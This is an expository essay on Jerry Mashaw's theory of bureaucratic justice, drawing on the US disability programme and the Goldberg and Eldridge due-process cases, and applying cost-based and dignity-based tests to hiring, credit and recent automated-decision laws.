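# Bureaucratic Justice as a Standard for Court, Hiring, Firing and Credit Decisions

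## What bureaucratic justice means

Bureaucratic justice is the justice of a process that makes decisions about large numbers of people. The term comes from Jerry Mashaw, a law professor at Yale, whose book *Bureaucratic Justice: Managing Social Security Disability Claims* (1983) examined how the United States government decides who is too disabled to work. Most of those decisions never reach a judge. Mashaw wanted to know what could still make them just, and he looked for the answer in the agency's rules, its files and the people who check its work.

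Courts, employers and lenders also decide individual cases by a routine they repeat thousands of times, and they now use software for parts of it. Mashaw wrote about a public agency carrying out a statute, so applying his standard to a court or a private firm is an argument by analogy.

### The disability programme around 1980

The Social Security Administration, a federal agency, ran two programmes for disabled people. Disability Insurance paid workers who had contributed through a payroll tax, in amounts based on their past wages. Supplemental Security Income paid people in need, whether or not they had ever worked. In 1982 Disability Insurance had 4.4 million beneficiaries, counting workers' spouses and children, and Supplemental Security Income paid 2.3 million disabled people, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Data and Materials Related to the Social Security Disability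 Insurance Program* (1982). New claims had averaged about 1.25 million a year since 1974. Liebman (1985), in *Disability Appeals in Social Security Programs*, a guide for federal judges, called the system "the largest system of administrative adjudication in the Western world".

Both programmes used the same strict legal test. The applicant had to be unable to do any substantial paid work because of a medically provable condition that was likely to last at least twelve months or end in death. An applicant who could no longer do his old job was still refused if he could, given his age, education and experience, do some other kind of work that existed in significant numbers in the national economy. This applied even if there was no vacancy near his home and no employer would have hired him.

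A claimant applied at a local Social Security office, where a clerk recorded his medical treatment, his daily activities and his work over the past fifteen years. The file then went to one of 54 state agencies working under federal contract, where a physician and a lay examiner decided the claim together, usually from the file alone. A claimant who lost could appeal through four more stages. The figures below, from the Senate Finance Committee, are for Disability Insurance claims in fiscal year 1981, except the average times, which are from 1982.

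| Stage | Who decides | Decisions | Share of all awards | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial decision | State agency: physician and lay examiner | 985,801 | 64.7% | 46 days |
| Reconsideration | A different team in the same state agency | 336,355 | 9.4% | 39 days |
| Hearing | Administrative law judge inside the federal agency | 199,151 | 25.3% | 165 days |
| Appeals Council | Fifteen-member federal body | 41,636 | 0.4% | 66 days |
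| Federal district court | Judge | 7,293 | about 0.2% | not available |

At the third stage, the claimant first met a decision-maker face to face, an administrative law judge (here called a "hearing judge"). The judge could summon medical and job experts and take new evidence. Nobody appeared to argue against the claim.

### Goldberg v. Kelly and the limits of hearings

Lawyers of the 1960s worried about a different danger, that an official could cut off a poor person's income and answer to nobody. Charles Reich, also at Yale, argued in his 1964 article "The New Property" that government benefits deserved the same legal protection as property, and that the state should not withdraw them without letting the recipient hear the case against him and reply to it. The Supreme Court applied due process to welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Due process is the constitutional guarantee of fair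 procedure when government takes away life, liberty or property. *Jumping* (1986), a review essay on Mashaw's writing about due process, describes the holding as requiring a full hearing before the government can end a recipient's welfare benefits.

The ruling changed the disability programmes unevenly. Supplemental Security Income is based on need, so the agency could not stop payments on medical grounds until it had offered the recipient an oral hearing. People on Disability Insurance got a letter and fifteen days to answer in writing, and the Court accepted this lesser procedure in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Meanwhile, lawyers cited *Goldberg* widely, and Mashaw counted 1,900 citations in a database search in 1981.

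Mashaw thought this enthusiasm misplaced. *Mashaw, Bureaucratic Justice* (Greenberg, 1984), a hostile review, quotes at length much of what his book says on the point. Greenberg was the hearing judge in charge of the agency's office in Springfield, Massachusetts. By his account, Mashaw wanted the Court to reverse *Goldberg*, or at least to read it as requiring as little procedure as possible. Mashaw accused administrative lawyers of a "sure instinct for the capillary" because they fussed over appeals, whose outcomes did not affect the great majority of cases.

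The 1981 figures illustrate his point. State agencies refused about 690,000 claims at the first stage, and roughly half of those claimants never asked for another review. Even fair hearings could not help any of them who qualified. Hearings also catch almost no mistaken awards, because people who receive a benefit by mistake have no reason to appeal. And when a hearing does correct a decision, it doesn't change how the examiner decides the next case, because hearing judges' decisions set no precedent for the state agencies.

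Mashaw also drew on the history of private disability insurance. Insurers sold disability policies in the 1920s. As unemployment rose, courts deciding one sympathetic case at a time broadened the risk those policies covered. Several insurers went bankrupt and the rest left the market. Mashaw concluded that a disability scheme needs tight administration and that adversarial adjudication will not provide it.

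Greenberg replied that appeals were no longer a minor part of the system, because appeals and awards on appeal had both grown enough to make a measurable difference to who got paid. He has a point, since hearing judges made a quarter of all awards in 1981. But the first-stage examiner still had the last word for most people who applied, so the two claims are compatible. The high share of refusals that hearing judges overturned is a separate puzzle, and either side can use it to support its case.

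### The definition

In 1983, Mashaw defined administrative justice as the "qualities of a decision process that provide arguments for the ...". He had set out the underlying scheme in a 1981 *Duke Law Journal* article, "Conflict and Compromise Among Models of Administrative Justice".

The definition requires arguments, so whether people tolerate a process or complain when they lose does not settle whether it is just. It applies to the process, so one wrong outcome does not make the whole process unjust. It also leaves open which qualities count, which lets several rival conceptions of justice fit under it. Halliday and Scott note in *A Cultural Analysis of Administrative Justice* that Mashaw meant only decisions by which public bodies carry out existing policy, and that he meant the first decision on a claim more than the process for complaining about it afterwards.

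Some definitions are broader. Administrative Law Matters' *Thinking about Administrative Justice* recounts that British legislation once used "administrative justice" for the overall system, including the law that governs decisions and the ways of airing grievances. The essay seems right to conclude that Mashaw's scheme is hard to improve on for front-line decisions but has little to offer on appeals and complaints.

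It is harder to say who has to find the arguments acceptable. Arvind, Halliday and Stirton (2024) point out in *Thought Styles on Administrative Justice Systems* that the people who design a system and the people who go through it may disagree about what makes it legitimate. An agency can be proud of its consistency while a claimant feels that nobody listened. Mashaw's definition does not settle which of them is right, but it does require the agency to state its argument.

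### Three models and one claim

Mashaw drew his three models from criticisms of the disability programme. Some critics wanted more accuracy and consistency, others wanted officials to respond to claimants' needs, and others wanted claimants to have a proper chance to argue their case. Each criticism reflected a different view of the programme's purpose. Mashaw called these views bureaucratic rationality, professional treatment and moral judgment, respectively. The last row of the table gives the fault each is most prone to.

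| | Bureaucratic rationality | Professional treatment | Moral judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of legitimacy | Correct application of rules that a legitimate authority has made | The training and expertise of the person who decides | A full and equal chance to make one's case |
| Goal | Sort true claims from false ones at reasonable cost | Meet the needs of the person concerned | Settle what the person deserves |
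| Who decides | Officials under supervision, following set rules | A professional, such as a doctor | An impartial decider who hears the parties |
| How facts are found | Officials gather records and fit them to set categories | Examination and experience, in a continuing relationship | Evidence and argument from the parties, often in person |
| Typical fault | Overlooks what the categories leave out | Results vary with the professional, and outsiders cannot easily check them | Slow and costly, and results vary with the decider |

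Suppose a 52-year-old warehouse loader who left school early injures his back. He can no longer lift as he used to, and he says pain stops him from sitting for long.

Under bureaucratic rationality, the decision depends on the facts of the man's circumstances. The examiner collects hospital records, pays for a further examination if they are thin, and takes five questions in a fixed order, stopping as soon as one settles the claim. The first is whether he earns more than about $300 a month. He does not, so the claim continues. The second is whether his impairment is severe, and it is. The third is whether it matches, or medically equals, an entry in the agency's published list of disabling conditions. He would win here if it did, but it falls just short. The fourth is whether he can still do his old job, and he cannot. The fifth is whether he could do any other job, for which the agency issued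 a set of tables in 1978, known as the grid. A decider first rates the heaviest work he can still manage as sedentary, light or medium. The table for that rating then gives "Disabled" or "Not Disabled" for each combination of age, education and work experience. Under the regulations, an unskilled worker of his age and schooling was disabled at the sedentary level but not at the light level, so his claim depends on that one rating. If he loses, the agency's justification is that it applied the rules to an accurate picture of him.

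Under professional treatment, the decision depends on what the claimant needs. A doctor, perhaps with a rehabilitation counsellor, sees him several times and tries a therapy. If that fails, they might arrange retraining, or support him for six months and then reassess him. Cash is one of several remedies. In a passage quoted by Halliday and Scott, Mashaw described this kind of judgment as "as much art as science" and always open to revision when conditions change. Accuracy in the examiner's sense hardly matters here. If the doctor refuses him a pension, the justification is that a qualified person trying to act in his interests thought something else would help him more. He may find that hard to dispute.

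Under moral judgment, the loader is someone claiming a right. He appears before an impartial decider, with a lawyer if he has one, and describes thirty years of loading lorries and what happens when he sits down. The decider has to settle whether he is believable and whether it is reasonable to expect such a man to start again at a desk. Mashaw called the second task "value defining", because no record or test contains the answer. If the loader loses, he has at least had his say, though a different decider might rule in favour of a man with the same back problem.

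The difference matters most where the rules give the least guidance. Liebman notes that the same ailment may cause disabling pain in one person and leave another able to work. The grid covered only limits on physical exertion. When the Supreme Court upheld it in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the justices divided the disability decision into two questions. A claimant may contest what she can still do, because that is a fact about her, but an agency may settle by a single rule for everyone whether jobs exist for people with those abilities, because that is a general fact. Mrs Campbell lost her challenge but later received benefits because of a psychological impairment.

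### Why the models crowd each other out

Mashaw found firm rules, a caring doctor and a proper hearing each attractive, but doubted that one process could combine all three equally. He wrote that the inner logic of any one of them "tends to drive the characteristics of the others ...".

*Campbell* shows how this happens. The court of appeals left the grid standing but wanted the agency to name particular jobs that Mrs Campbell could do, so that she could try to show that she couldn't do them. But if every claimant may reopen the question of which jobs exist, the grid no longer settles it, and the agency has to go back to hearing expert testimony in each case. The Supreme Court reversed for that reason. Conversely, where the grid does settle a question, a hearing on it is a formality.

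Doctors face the same strain. When a state agency reviewed someone already receiving benefits and needed a new examination, it could ask the patient's own physician to do it. The agency then had to tell the physician that the report might end the patient's benefits, and if the physician objected, it looked for another. A doctor who serves a patient is an awkward source of neutral facts about him. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, cite Mashaw for the same contrast between programme administrators and physicians, and consider it one reason disability decisions remain inconsistent however carefully officials draft the standards.

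The agency came into open conflict with the hearing judges when it faced a growing backlog and set goals for how many cases each judge should finish. The judges answered that the goals threatened their independence and could lower the quality of their decisions. More facts would not have settled the dispute, because a manager who thinks in terms of bureaucratic rationality sees such a goal as ordinary cost control, while a judge who thinks in terms of moral judgment sees it as pressure to stop listening.

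Real systems can mix these models. *The Organization of Administrative Justice Systems* (Kagan, 2006) describes how the disability programme first applies detailed rules to written facts, then on appeal lets claimants speak in person, often with a lawyer. The crowding-out thesis is best read as a claim about a tendency. Elements of several models can coexist, especially at separate stages, but one usually dominates, and adding part of another is likely to cause conflict where they meet.

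### Why Mashaw chose bureaucratic rationality

Mashaw judged that bureaucratic rationality, at least as the Social Security Administration practised it, was "a promising form of administrative justice". He argued that it let the public pursue a common purpose without sacrificing individual or democratic ideals too much.

One argument for bureaucratic justice is that Congress has already decided who deserves a benefit, so an official who weighs desert afresh in each file, or a doctor who puts the patient first, replaces that decision with their own. Another is that with a million claims a year, justice depends mostly on what thousands of examiners do on an ordinary day, and supervision reaches all of them while appeals reach only some. Uniform rules also address a fear of discretion that Kagan finds on both sides of politics. Conservatives worry that sympathetic officials will pay the undeserving,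 and people on the left worry that moralistic ones will turn away the needy.

In practice the preference makes demands on an agency, and an agency that skips them has no claim to the name:

- It needs clear rules, so that two examiners with the same file reach the same answer. Mashaw was scathing about open-ended lists of factors. Telling thousands of deciders to settle millions of claims by values with no stated weights was, he wrote, "simply not to be serious about systemic rationality".
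- It has to find the facts itself, and pay for them. A good rule applied to a thin file produces error, and does so consistently. State agencies bought a medical examination in 39.5 per cent of initial decisions between October 1981 and May 1982.
- Someone has to supervise. The federal agency reviewed a sample of the state agencies' decisions, and Mashaw wanted its managers to issue rules that would bind the hearing judges as well.
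- Like cases should come out alike across offices, deciders and stages of appeal. The programme plainly failed at this, as Mashaw acknowledged.
- The cost must be reasonable. The aim is to keep two costs low when added together: the cost of wrong decisions, in either direction, and the cost of deciding. One more examination is worth buying if it prevents errors that would do more harm than its price.

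Mashaw wanted to include some elements of the other models, moral judgment and professional treatment, in a process that rules would still govern. He proposed experiments in which the claimant would meet an official at the reconsideration stage, have a representative at public expense, or go before a panel drawn from several professions.

Greenberg rejected Mashaw's argument and called the book "a paean to the unleashed bureaucracy". He agreed that the programme was close to anarchy, with state examiners following internal instructions and each hearing judge reading the law in his own way. But he wanted to fix this with published precedents and public rulemaking, while Mashaw wanted to give managers more power. He objected more deeply to the statute, because Congress had written a vague test to serve conflicting aims, and even good managers cannot ensure that a rule is applied accurately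 when it has no settled meaning.

That objection is fundamental because bureaucratic rationality depends for its legitimacy on a decision that someone else has already made. If the legislature left open the question of who deserves support, the officials who draft the tables are making that judgment themselves and presenting it as administration. Mashaw knew that the agency had adopted the grid "over the objections of virtually all the participants in the rulemaking process", but he did not think this a reason to strike it down. A reader can accept his case for rules and still want to know who wrote them and with what authority.

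### A wide sense and a narrow one

Writers use "bureaucratic justice" in a wide and a narrow sense. In the wide sense, it means the justice of any mass decision process, judged by whatever qualities make its decisions acceptable. Professional treatment and moral judgment are therefore also forms of it. Kagan's later essay *Varieties of Bureaucratic Justice*, which builds on Mashaw's three models, uses the wide sense in its title. In the narrow sense, the term means only bureaucratic rationality. For example, *Overcoming Gridlock*, an article on the twenty-five years after *Campbell*, sums up Mashaw's theory as accuracy, consistency and baseline fairness through obedience to central rules.

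The two senses are easy to confuse because Mashaw described three models and then backed one. Someone who says that an automated lending system "meets the standard of bureaucratic justice" may mean only that it applies its rules consistently. The wide sense also requires asking whether consistency is the right argument for this decision, or whether the person needed an expert or a hearing. Since the narrow idea already has its own name, it is clearer to keep "bureaucratic justice" for the wide one.

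In either sense, the book's argument depends on its setting. The Social Security Administration spent public money under a statute, and it could point to an elected legislature when a claimant asked why eligibility was defined as it was. An employer or a bank writes its own criteria for its own ends. It can apply them just as accurately and consistently, but it must justify the criteria themselves without appealing to a legislature.

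## Which decisions carry a heavier burden

A decider can justify itself by keeping records, testing its methods, giving notice and reasons, allowing review and answering for its mistakes. These duties make up its accountability burden. They take time and money, and few people would want an employer to hold a hearing for a minor decision such as changing the time of someone's lunch break. Consequential decisions carry the heavier burden. These are decisions about one person that have a legal or similarly serious effect on liberty, livelihood or access to money.

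That definition settles the easy cases, but some decisions are more serious than others, and someone still has to work out how many safeguards each level of seriousness calls for. American constitutional law has a well-known method for this from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the 1976 case in which the Supreme Court let the Social Security Administration stop a man's disability payments without first holding a hearing.

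### Eldridge's case and the three factors

Eldridge began receiving Disability Insurance in 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. Four years later the state agency sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that he was no better. The agency collected reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that his disability appeared to have ended, gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence to see that he was disabled. It stopped his payments anyway. He could have asked for a reconsideration and then a hearing, with back pay if he won. He sued instead, arguing that the hearing had to come before the payments stopped, as it did for welfare recipients under *Goldberg*.

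Two lower courts agreed with him, and the Supreme Court reversed. Its opinion, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints, tells courts to weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and how far a further safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time the safeguard would take

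The Court noted that Eldridge would receive every missed payment if he eventually won, so his private interest was in having an income in the meantime. *Goldberg* had concerned people "on the very margin of subsistence", whereas Disability Insurance did not depend on need, and a recipient might have savings, a working spouse or a private pension. The Court conceded that the hardship could still be significant. More than a year passed between the cut-off and a decision after a hearing, and a person too disabled to work could hardly take a temporary job, as a dismissed employee might.

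The Court thought a hearing would do little to reduce the risk of error. Disability reviews depended mostly on doctors' written reports, while welfare cases often depended on whether someone was telling the truth. A recipient could also read his whole file and respond to it before the payments stopped. Eldridge's supporters pointed to how often appeals succeeded. The reversal rate was 58.6 per cent for reconsideration decisions that people appealed, or 3.3 per cent overall. The Court gave these numbers limited weight because claimants could add new evidence at any stage, so a reversal might only reflect a change in the file.

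The Court expected most recipients to demand a hearing if their payments continued until it took place. The programme would then pay for the hearings and for benefits to people who turned out to be ineligible. The Court warned that this money might "come out of the pockets of the deserving".

The same reasoning had already led to different procedures for different losses. The Court had required something close to a trial before the loss only for welfare. A federal employee facing dismissal got a copy of the charge, time to answer in writing and a chance to appear in person, but a full hearing only after being dismissed. Before revoking a driving licence, a state had to hold a hearing, but only on whether there was probable cause to think the driver was at fault.

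The Court also said that procedures should be designed for ordinary cases, "not the rare exceptions". That suits a designer, who has to choose one procedure for everybody, but it is hard on someone like the warehouse loader whose claim depends on whether the decider believes him about his pain.

### The factors as a cost test

The opinion contains no equation, but the three factors fit into one easily. Let *p₀* be the share of decisions that wrong someone under the existing procedure and *p₁* the share that would do so with a further safeguard. Let *L* be the loss from one wrongful decision, and *C* the cost of the safeguard per decision. Without the safeguard, the average decision carries an expected loss of *p₀L*. With it, the expected loss is *p₁L*, plus the cost *C*. The safeguard is therefore worth adding when

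(*p₀* − *p₁*) × *L* > *C*

or, put as a threshold, when *L* is greater than *C* ÷ (*p₀* − *p₁*).

An imaginary organisation makes 1,000 decisions a year and wrongs 60 people, an error rate of 6 per cent. Having a trained reviewer check every decision would cost $200 a case and lower the rate to 4 per cent. The organisation would spend $200,000 to spare 20 people, or $10,000 for each. The review is therefore worth its cost if a wrongful decision costs the person more than $10,000.

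Targeting the safeguard can greatly reduce its cost. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 decisions are refusals, and all 60 wrongful decisions are among them. If the reviewer checks only refusals and catches the same 20 errors, the cost falls to $60,000 and the threshold to $3,000. But nobody then checks the approvals, and a wrongful approval also harms someone. If the reviewer is lenient and adds one wrongful approval for every 100 decisions, at $4,000 each, the cost rises by $40 per decision. In the original case, where she checks every decision, this would raise the threshold from $10,000 to $12,000.

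The original test justifies paying for a reviewer in some decisions but not in others. If a company wrongly dismisses a worker who earns $50,000 a year and she needs four months to find a similar job, she loses about $16,700 in wages, before counting lost insurance or the difficulty of explaining the dismissal at her next interview. Reducing the error rate by two percentage points is worth about $333 a case to people in her position, which justifies the $200 reviewer. If a lender wrongly refuses someone a $500 credit line and he pays an extra $100 to borrow the money elsewhere, the same improvement is worth $2 a case. That is too little to justify a reviewer, but the lender could still afford an automatic message giving the main reason for the refusal and a link for correcting a mistaken record.

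The burden therefore shrinks as the stakes fall but does not disappear, and most of the difficulty is in estimating *L*. *Eldridge* suggests considering how much the person loses, for how long, whether winning later makes up for it, and what else the person can live on in the meantime. Back pay can partly reverse a benefits error, but an applicant whom an employer wrongly rejects normally gets nothing later and usually never learns of the error. Dollar figures also understate losses to poor people, since $100 means more to someone choosing between rent and food. *Goldberg* rested on that point, and a designer who uses the same *L* for everyone ignores it.

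### Mashaw's objections and his alternative

In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976), Mashaw faulted the Court for concentrating on technique when the harder questions were about value. In the subtitle, he called the Court's test "Three Factors in Search of a Theory of Value". He developed the argument in a 1985 book, *Due Process in the Administrative State*. Cass (1986), in a review with the same title, sets out Mashaw's reasoning and then criticises it.

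One of Mashaw's complaints was that the calculus requires an enormous amount of information about what procedures achieve and how much people value the things at stake. In the example of the invented reviewer, the organisation would need about 1,900 cases with her and another 1,900 without her to distinguish a 4 per cent error rate from a 6 per cent one by the usual statistical standards (5 per cent significance, 80 per cent power). It would also need to know the right answer in every case. The Court decided *Eldridge* with much less information. The two sides disagreed about the reversal rate by a factor of nearly eighteen. They also gave widely different estimates of the cost of hearings, and the Court said only that the burden "would not be insubstantial".

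Mashaw thought that judges who lack the numbers can use the formula to justify either stepping in or staying out. If the whole question is one of costs and benefits, a judge who takes the formula seriously may never have a reason to overrule legislatures, which are better placed to work out, for example, whether society gains by paying public employees more and giving them less job security. This objection has less force against an organisation designing its own process, which can run trials and count its own errors, though it still has to guess at *L*.

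Mashaw also objected that the formula leaves things out even when its numbers are good. Suppose two lenders each make the wrong decision on 4 per cent of applicants, but one explains its refusals and lets people respond, while the other just sends a form letter. They are equally accurate and the second is cheaper, so it does better on the cost test. Mashaw accepted that accuracy mattered, but he thought it stood in for something else.

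In 1985 he proposed dignity as the basis of due process, which he said protects legal arrangements that "preserve the preconditions for moral agency and self-respect". Above all, in his view, the state must not subject one person to the will of another. A process respects people when it is understandable, rational and consistent, lets them take part, and leaves them some privacy. Accuracy still matters, because nobody can plan a life around decisions that ignore the facts.

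People can avoid domination by consenting to a decision or by living under general, impersonal rules. Mashaw derived four ideal kinds of process from this. Negotiation needs actual consent, voting needs a real opportunity to participate, bureaucratic administration has to be rational and efficient, and adjudication has to be fair. He argued that administration suits disputes about facts and adjudication suits conflicts of values. The idea that impersonal rules can prevent domination fits well with his earlier defence of bureaucratic rationality, since an examiner bound by a published table has little room to impose her own will on a claimant.

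Cass admired the book but did not think its theory worked. He wrote that, to be useful to judges, it has to explain why and when courts may override other branches of government. Dignity does neither reliably. Majority rule is itself a way of respecting people, so a claim to a hearing sets one form of respect against another, with no obvious way to weigh the two. Negotiation and voting, as ideal types, only restate the question of when courts should defer. The line between administration and adjudication is artificial, as Mashaw admitted. Cass concluded that Mashaw could not show his preference for wider judicial protection to be "more than a matter of taste".

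Much of this criticism depends on the judge's position. Someone designing a hiring process does not need a theory of when to overrule Congress, and she can use the two approaches for different purposes. The cost test helps her decide how much to spend on accuracy. Dignity supports a minimum that she owes people regardless of cost, which is to tell them that a decision is being made, decide by a rule rather than on a whim, and give a reason they can follow. Cass's second objection still applies when respecting people takes a lot of time or money. For example, if a rejected applicant wants an hour of someone's time, Mashaw's theory gives her no figure for what that hour is worth.

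### Whether private firms carry the burden

Due process restrains governments, and Mashaw's argument about dignity is also about state power, so neither *Eldridge* nor his 1985 book establishes any duty for banks. Holding firms to a similar standard requires a different justification.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues that a firm's software should be compared with the formal procedure it replaces, not with a single manager, who is also biased and unable to explain every judgment. Firms seldom leave hiring or lending to one person's judgment. Like public agencies, they use formal procedures with assigned roles, which they adopted partly to control the whims of individuals. Software that replaces such a procedure should therefore keep its protections, including relevant evidence, openness and a chance to challenge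 the result. This argument is the closest link between Mashaw's agency and a private firm, because it depends on the kind of process and not on whether the organization is public or private.

The chapter then argues that a firm that decides who gets a job or a loan has power over people, and that the more power it has, the more it needs them to see that power as legitimate. Otherwise they resist, often through the law. This is partly advice to firms about avoiding trouble, and a firm might satisfy it with good public relations. The chapter's stronger claim is moral, that when the stakes are high enough, deciders owe some justification "out of respect for the interests of people affected". Few of us would accept an employer who chose staff by the colour of their trainers, even if there were another employer nearby.

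Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, disagree about that employer. They ask what a rejected applicant could mean by calling a decision arbitrary. If she means that it was unpredictable, her complaint has force mainly where the employer announced its criteria and she relied on them. If she means that it followed no rule, the complaint does not fit software, which follows rules by definition. If she means that it was unreasonable, she has to say by what standard. Employers and lenders do not generally have a duty to act in the public's interest or the applicant's. She could still object that the method served the employer's own aims badly, but it is hard to see why the employer would owe it to her to pursue its own interests efficiently.

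On Creel and Hellman's view, a manager who interviews only people in purple shoelaces is foolish but wrongs nobody. They make exceptions for broken promises and for discrimination by race or sex, and they think criminal justice carries its own duty of accuracy. If they are right, accuracy, one of Mashaw's main requirements, does not carry over to hiring. A disability claimant can demand an accurate decision because a statute entitles him to benefits if he qualifies, but a job applicant has no such entitlement.

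Their conclusion changes when many employers use the same tool, because a person it misjudges can't avoid the error by applying to another of them. In 2021 more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same screening product, HireVue. Suppose ten employers each have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is one in ten billion. If all ten use one program that gives the same answer every time, the chance is one in ten. Her expected number of wrongful rejections is one in either case, and each firm's error rate is still 10 per cent, so an audit of any single firm would find no difference. Real employers' errors were never fully independent, since employers share prejudices and read the same CVs.

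Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of a large part of an important field requires a justification. A tool that works badly provides none. Even a tool that works well may not provide enough, because profit is a weak reason to close a whole profession to someone. The burden grows with how much of the field is closed and how much the field matters. Ordinary fairness statistics can miss the problem, because a tool can treat men and women equally well on average and still reject the same individuals everywhere.

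Their remedy is to pick a model at random for each decision. Several models often perform equally well while making different mistakes. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all except Alice. An employer that chooses between the two at random loses no accuracy, and neither Alice nor Juan is rejected everywhere.

It remains uncertain how common such exclusion is. Creel and Hellman infer it mainly from image recognition and medicine, where developers train rival systems on the same few datasets, and they only suspect the same of hiring and lending. They also quote other scholars' finding that, for 29 per cent of consumers, the scores from the three American credit bureaus lay 50 points or more apart. That discrepancy is alarming, but it is also some evidence against widespread exclusion in lending, because a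 borrower whom one lender refuses may do better with a lender that uses another bureau. A practical problem is that an employer's burden comes to depend on what software its rivals buy, which it may not know and cannot control. This is a reason to put part of the burden on the vendor.

The opposing case begins with freedom of contract. An employer or lender risks its own money, and an applicant is just as free to turn down an offer without giving reasons. A lender that has to hear appeals will pass the cost on to its borrowers, so the Court's warning that deserving people may end up paying for safeguards applies to private firms too. Competition is also supposed to take the place of regulation. A bank that refuses good borrowers for silly reasons loses profits to its rivals, and in time it changes its rules or shrinks. A benefits agency faces no similar pressure, because the government has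 a monopoly over many of its decisions.

This argument has considerable merit, and it explains why nobody proposes a trial for every rejected job applicant. But competition punishes errors according to what they cost the firm. An employer with 300 applications for one post loses almost nothing by rejecting a good candidate, because there are others in the pile, while the candidate may lose months of wages. In terms of the cost test, the market leads the firm to replace *L* with its own loss, and the two can differ enormously. Competition also protects people only if rival firms decide differently, and a shared tool removes that condition.

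Freedom of contract is strongest when a small firm turns away a stranger who has plenty of alternatives. It weakens as the firm or its software vendor dominates more of a field, and as people come to rely on the decider, as an employee of ten years does. Even then, the argument supports a lighter burden than a public agency bears. A firm may choose its own aims within the law, but it can reasonably be required to show that its criteria serve those aims, that it applied them to correct facts, and that the person had some way to point out a mistake.

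### How general laws draw the line

Legislators have mostly listed the decisions that carry a heavier burden, without setting out a philosophical basis for the choice. The table compares six general rules on automated decisions and omits laws that cover only one kind of decision. Its entries for the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), Canada and US federal agencies describe the rules as first issued, so anyone who has to comply should check for later amendments.

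| Rule | Where it draws the line | Main duties | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions made solely by automated means, with legal or similarly significant effects | A right not to face such a decision, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws; where a contract or consent permits one, the person can ask for human intervention and contest it | May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk list | Listed uses, including hiring, dismissal, credit scoring, public benefits and assistance to judges | Risk management, data quality checks, records, accuracy and human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 for listed uses |
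| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Software output that materially influences a decision in one of seven fields | Notice, an explanation after a bad outcome, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027 |
| California, automated-decision rules | Software that substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision | Notice before use, access to information, and an opt-out or a human appeal | 1 January 2027 |
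| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal administrative decisions, graded in four levels by the severity and duration of their effects | Review, explanation and human involvement that increase with the level | April 2019 |
| US federal agencies, high-impact AI | AI output that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety | Testing before use, impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a route of appeal | Memorandum of April 2025 |

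Several of these rules have changed recently, and most of the changes reduce or delay duties. EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay the AI Act. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products and 2 December 2027 for the rest.

Colorado went further and replaced its law before it took effect. The 2024 Colorado AI Act would have required impact assessments, which are written studies of a system's likely harms. The governor signed its repeal on 14 May 2026, and the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists these assessments among the duties removed. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed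 and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is an example of how a legislature defines "serious" decisions. It covers seven fields: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services. Within them, a decision counts if it affects someone's access, eligibility, selection or pay, or if it sets terms bad enough to amount to a refusal. The software's output must also be more than a trivial factor and must affect the result, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The law excludes routine scheduling, advertising and fraud prevention. It also does not cover the criminal courts, which are not among the seven fields.

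After a bad outcome, the organisation has thirty days to describe the decision in plain language and explain the software's part in it. The person can ask the organisation to correct false data, but not an opinion, a prediction or a score. She can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". That phrase applies something like *Eldridge*'s third factor to private business. It is unclear whether the organisation must weigh the expense against the person's loss, as the cost test would, or only against its own budget.

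EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from a privacy advocacy group, objects that many of the industries likely to use such software are exempt, that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that individuals cannot sue. Business groups worry instead about the burden of complying. In October 2026, when the detailed rules were still an interim draft, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that companies needed at least twelve months to comply after the final rules were published. He also complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. Colorado is therefore deciding how much procedure to require without a figure for *C*, a problem Mashaw would have recognised.

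*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states and finds that software must play a much larger part in a decision to be covered in California than in Colorado. California's rules apply only if a business decides without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the result. A bank whose loan officer does all this with a computer-generated score is outside California's rules, but in Colorado it is covered if the score affects the outcome. California also exempts smaller businesses, roughly those with revenue under $28 million that do not handle personal data on a large scale, while Colorado has no size limit and includes non-profits. Where California's rules do apply, they require more. A business must generally offer either a way to opt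 out of the software or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with exceptions that include one for some hiring tools.

Article 22 of the GDPR also depends on whether a human takes part in the decision. That gives organisations a reason to add a capable reviewer, which may be an improvement. But human involvement has little to do with the stakes. The dismissed worker loses the same $16,700 whether a program or a supervisor made the mistake, and none of the six rules places a burden on a supervisor who decides without software. Mashaw's standard would place one, because the examiners he studied worked mostly from paper files.

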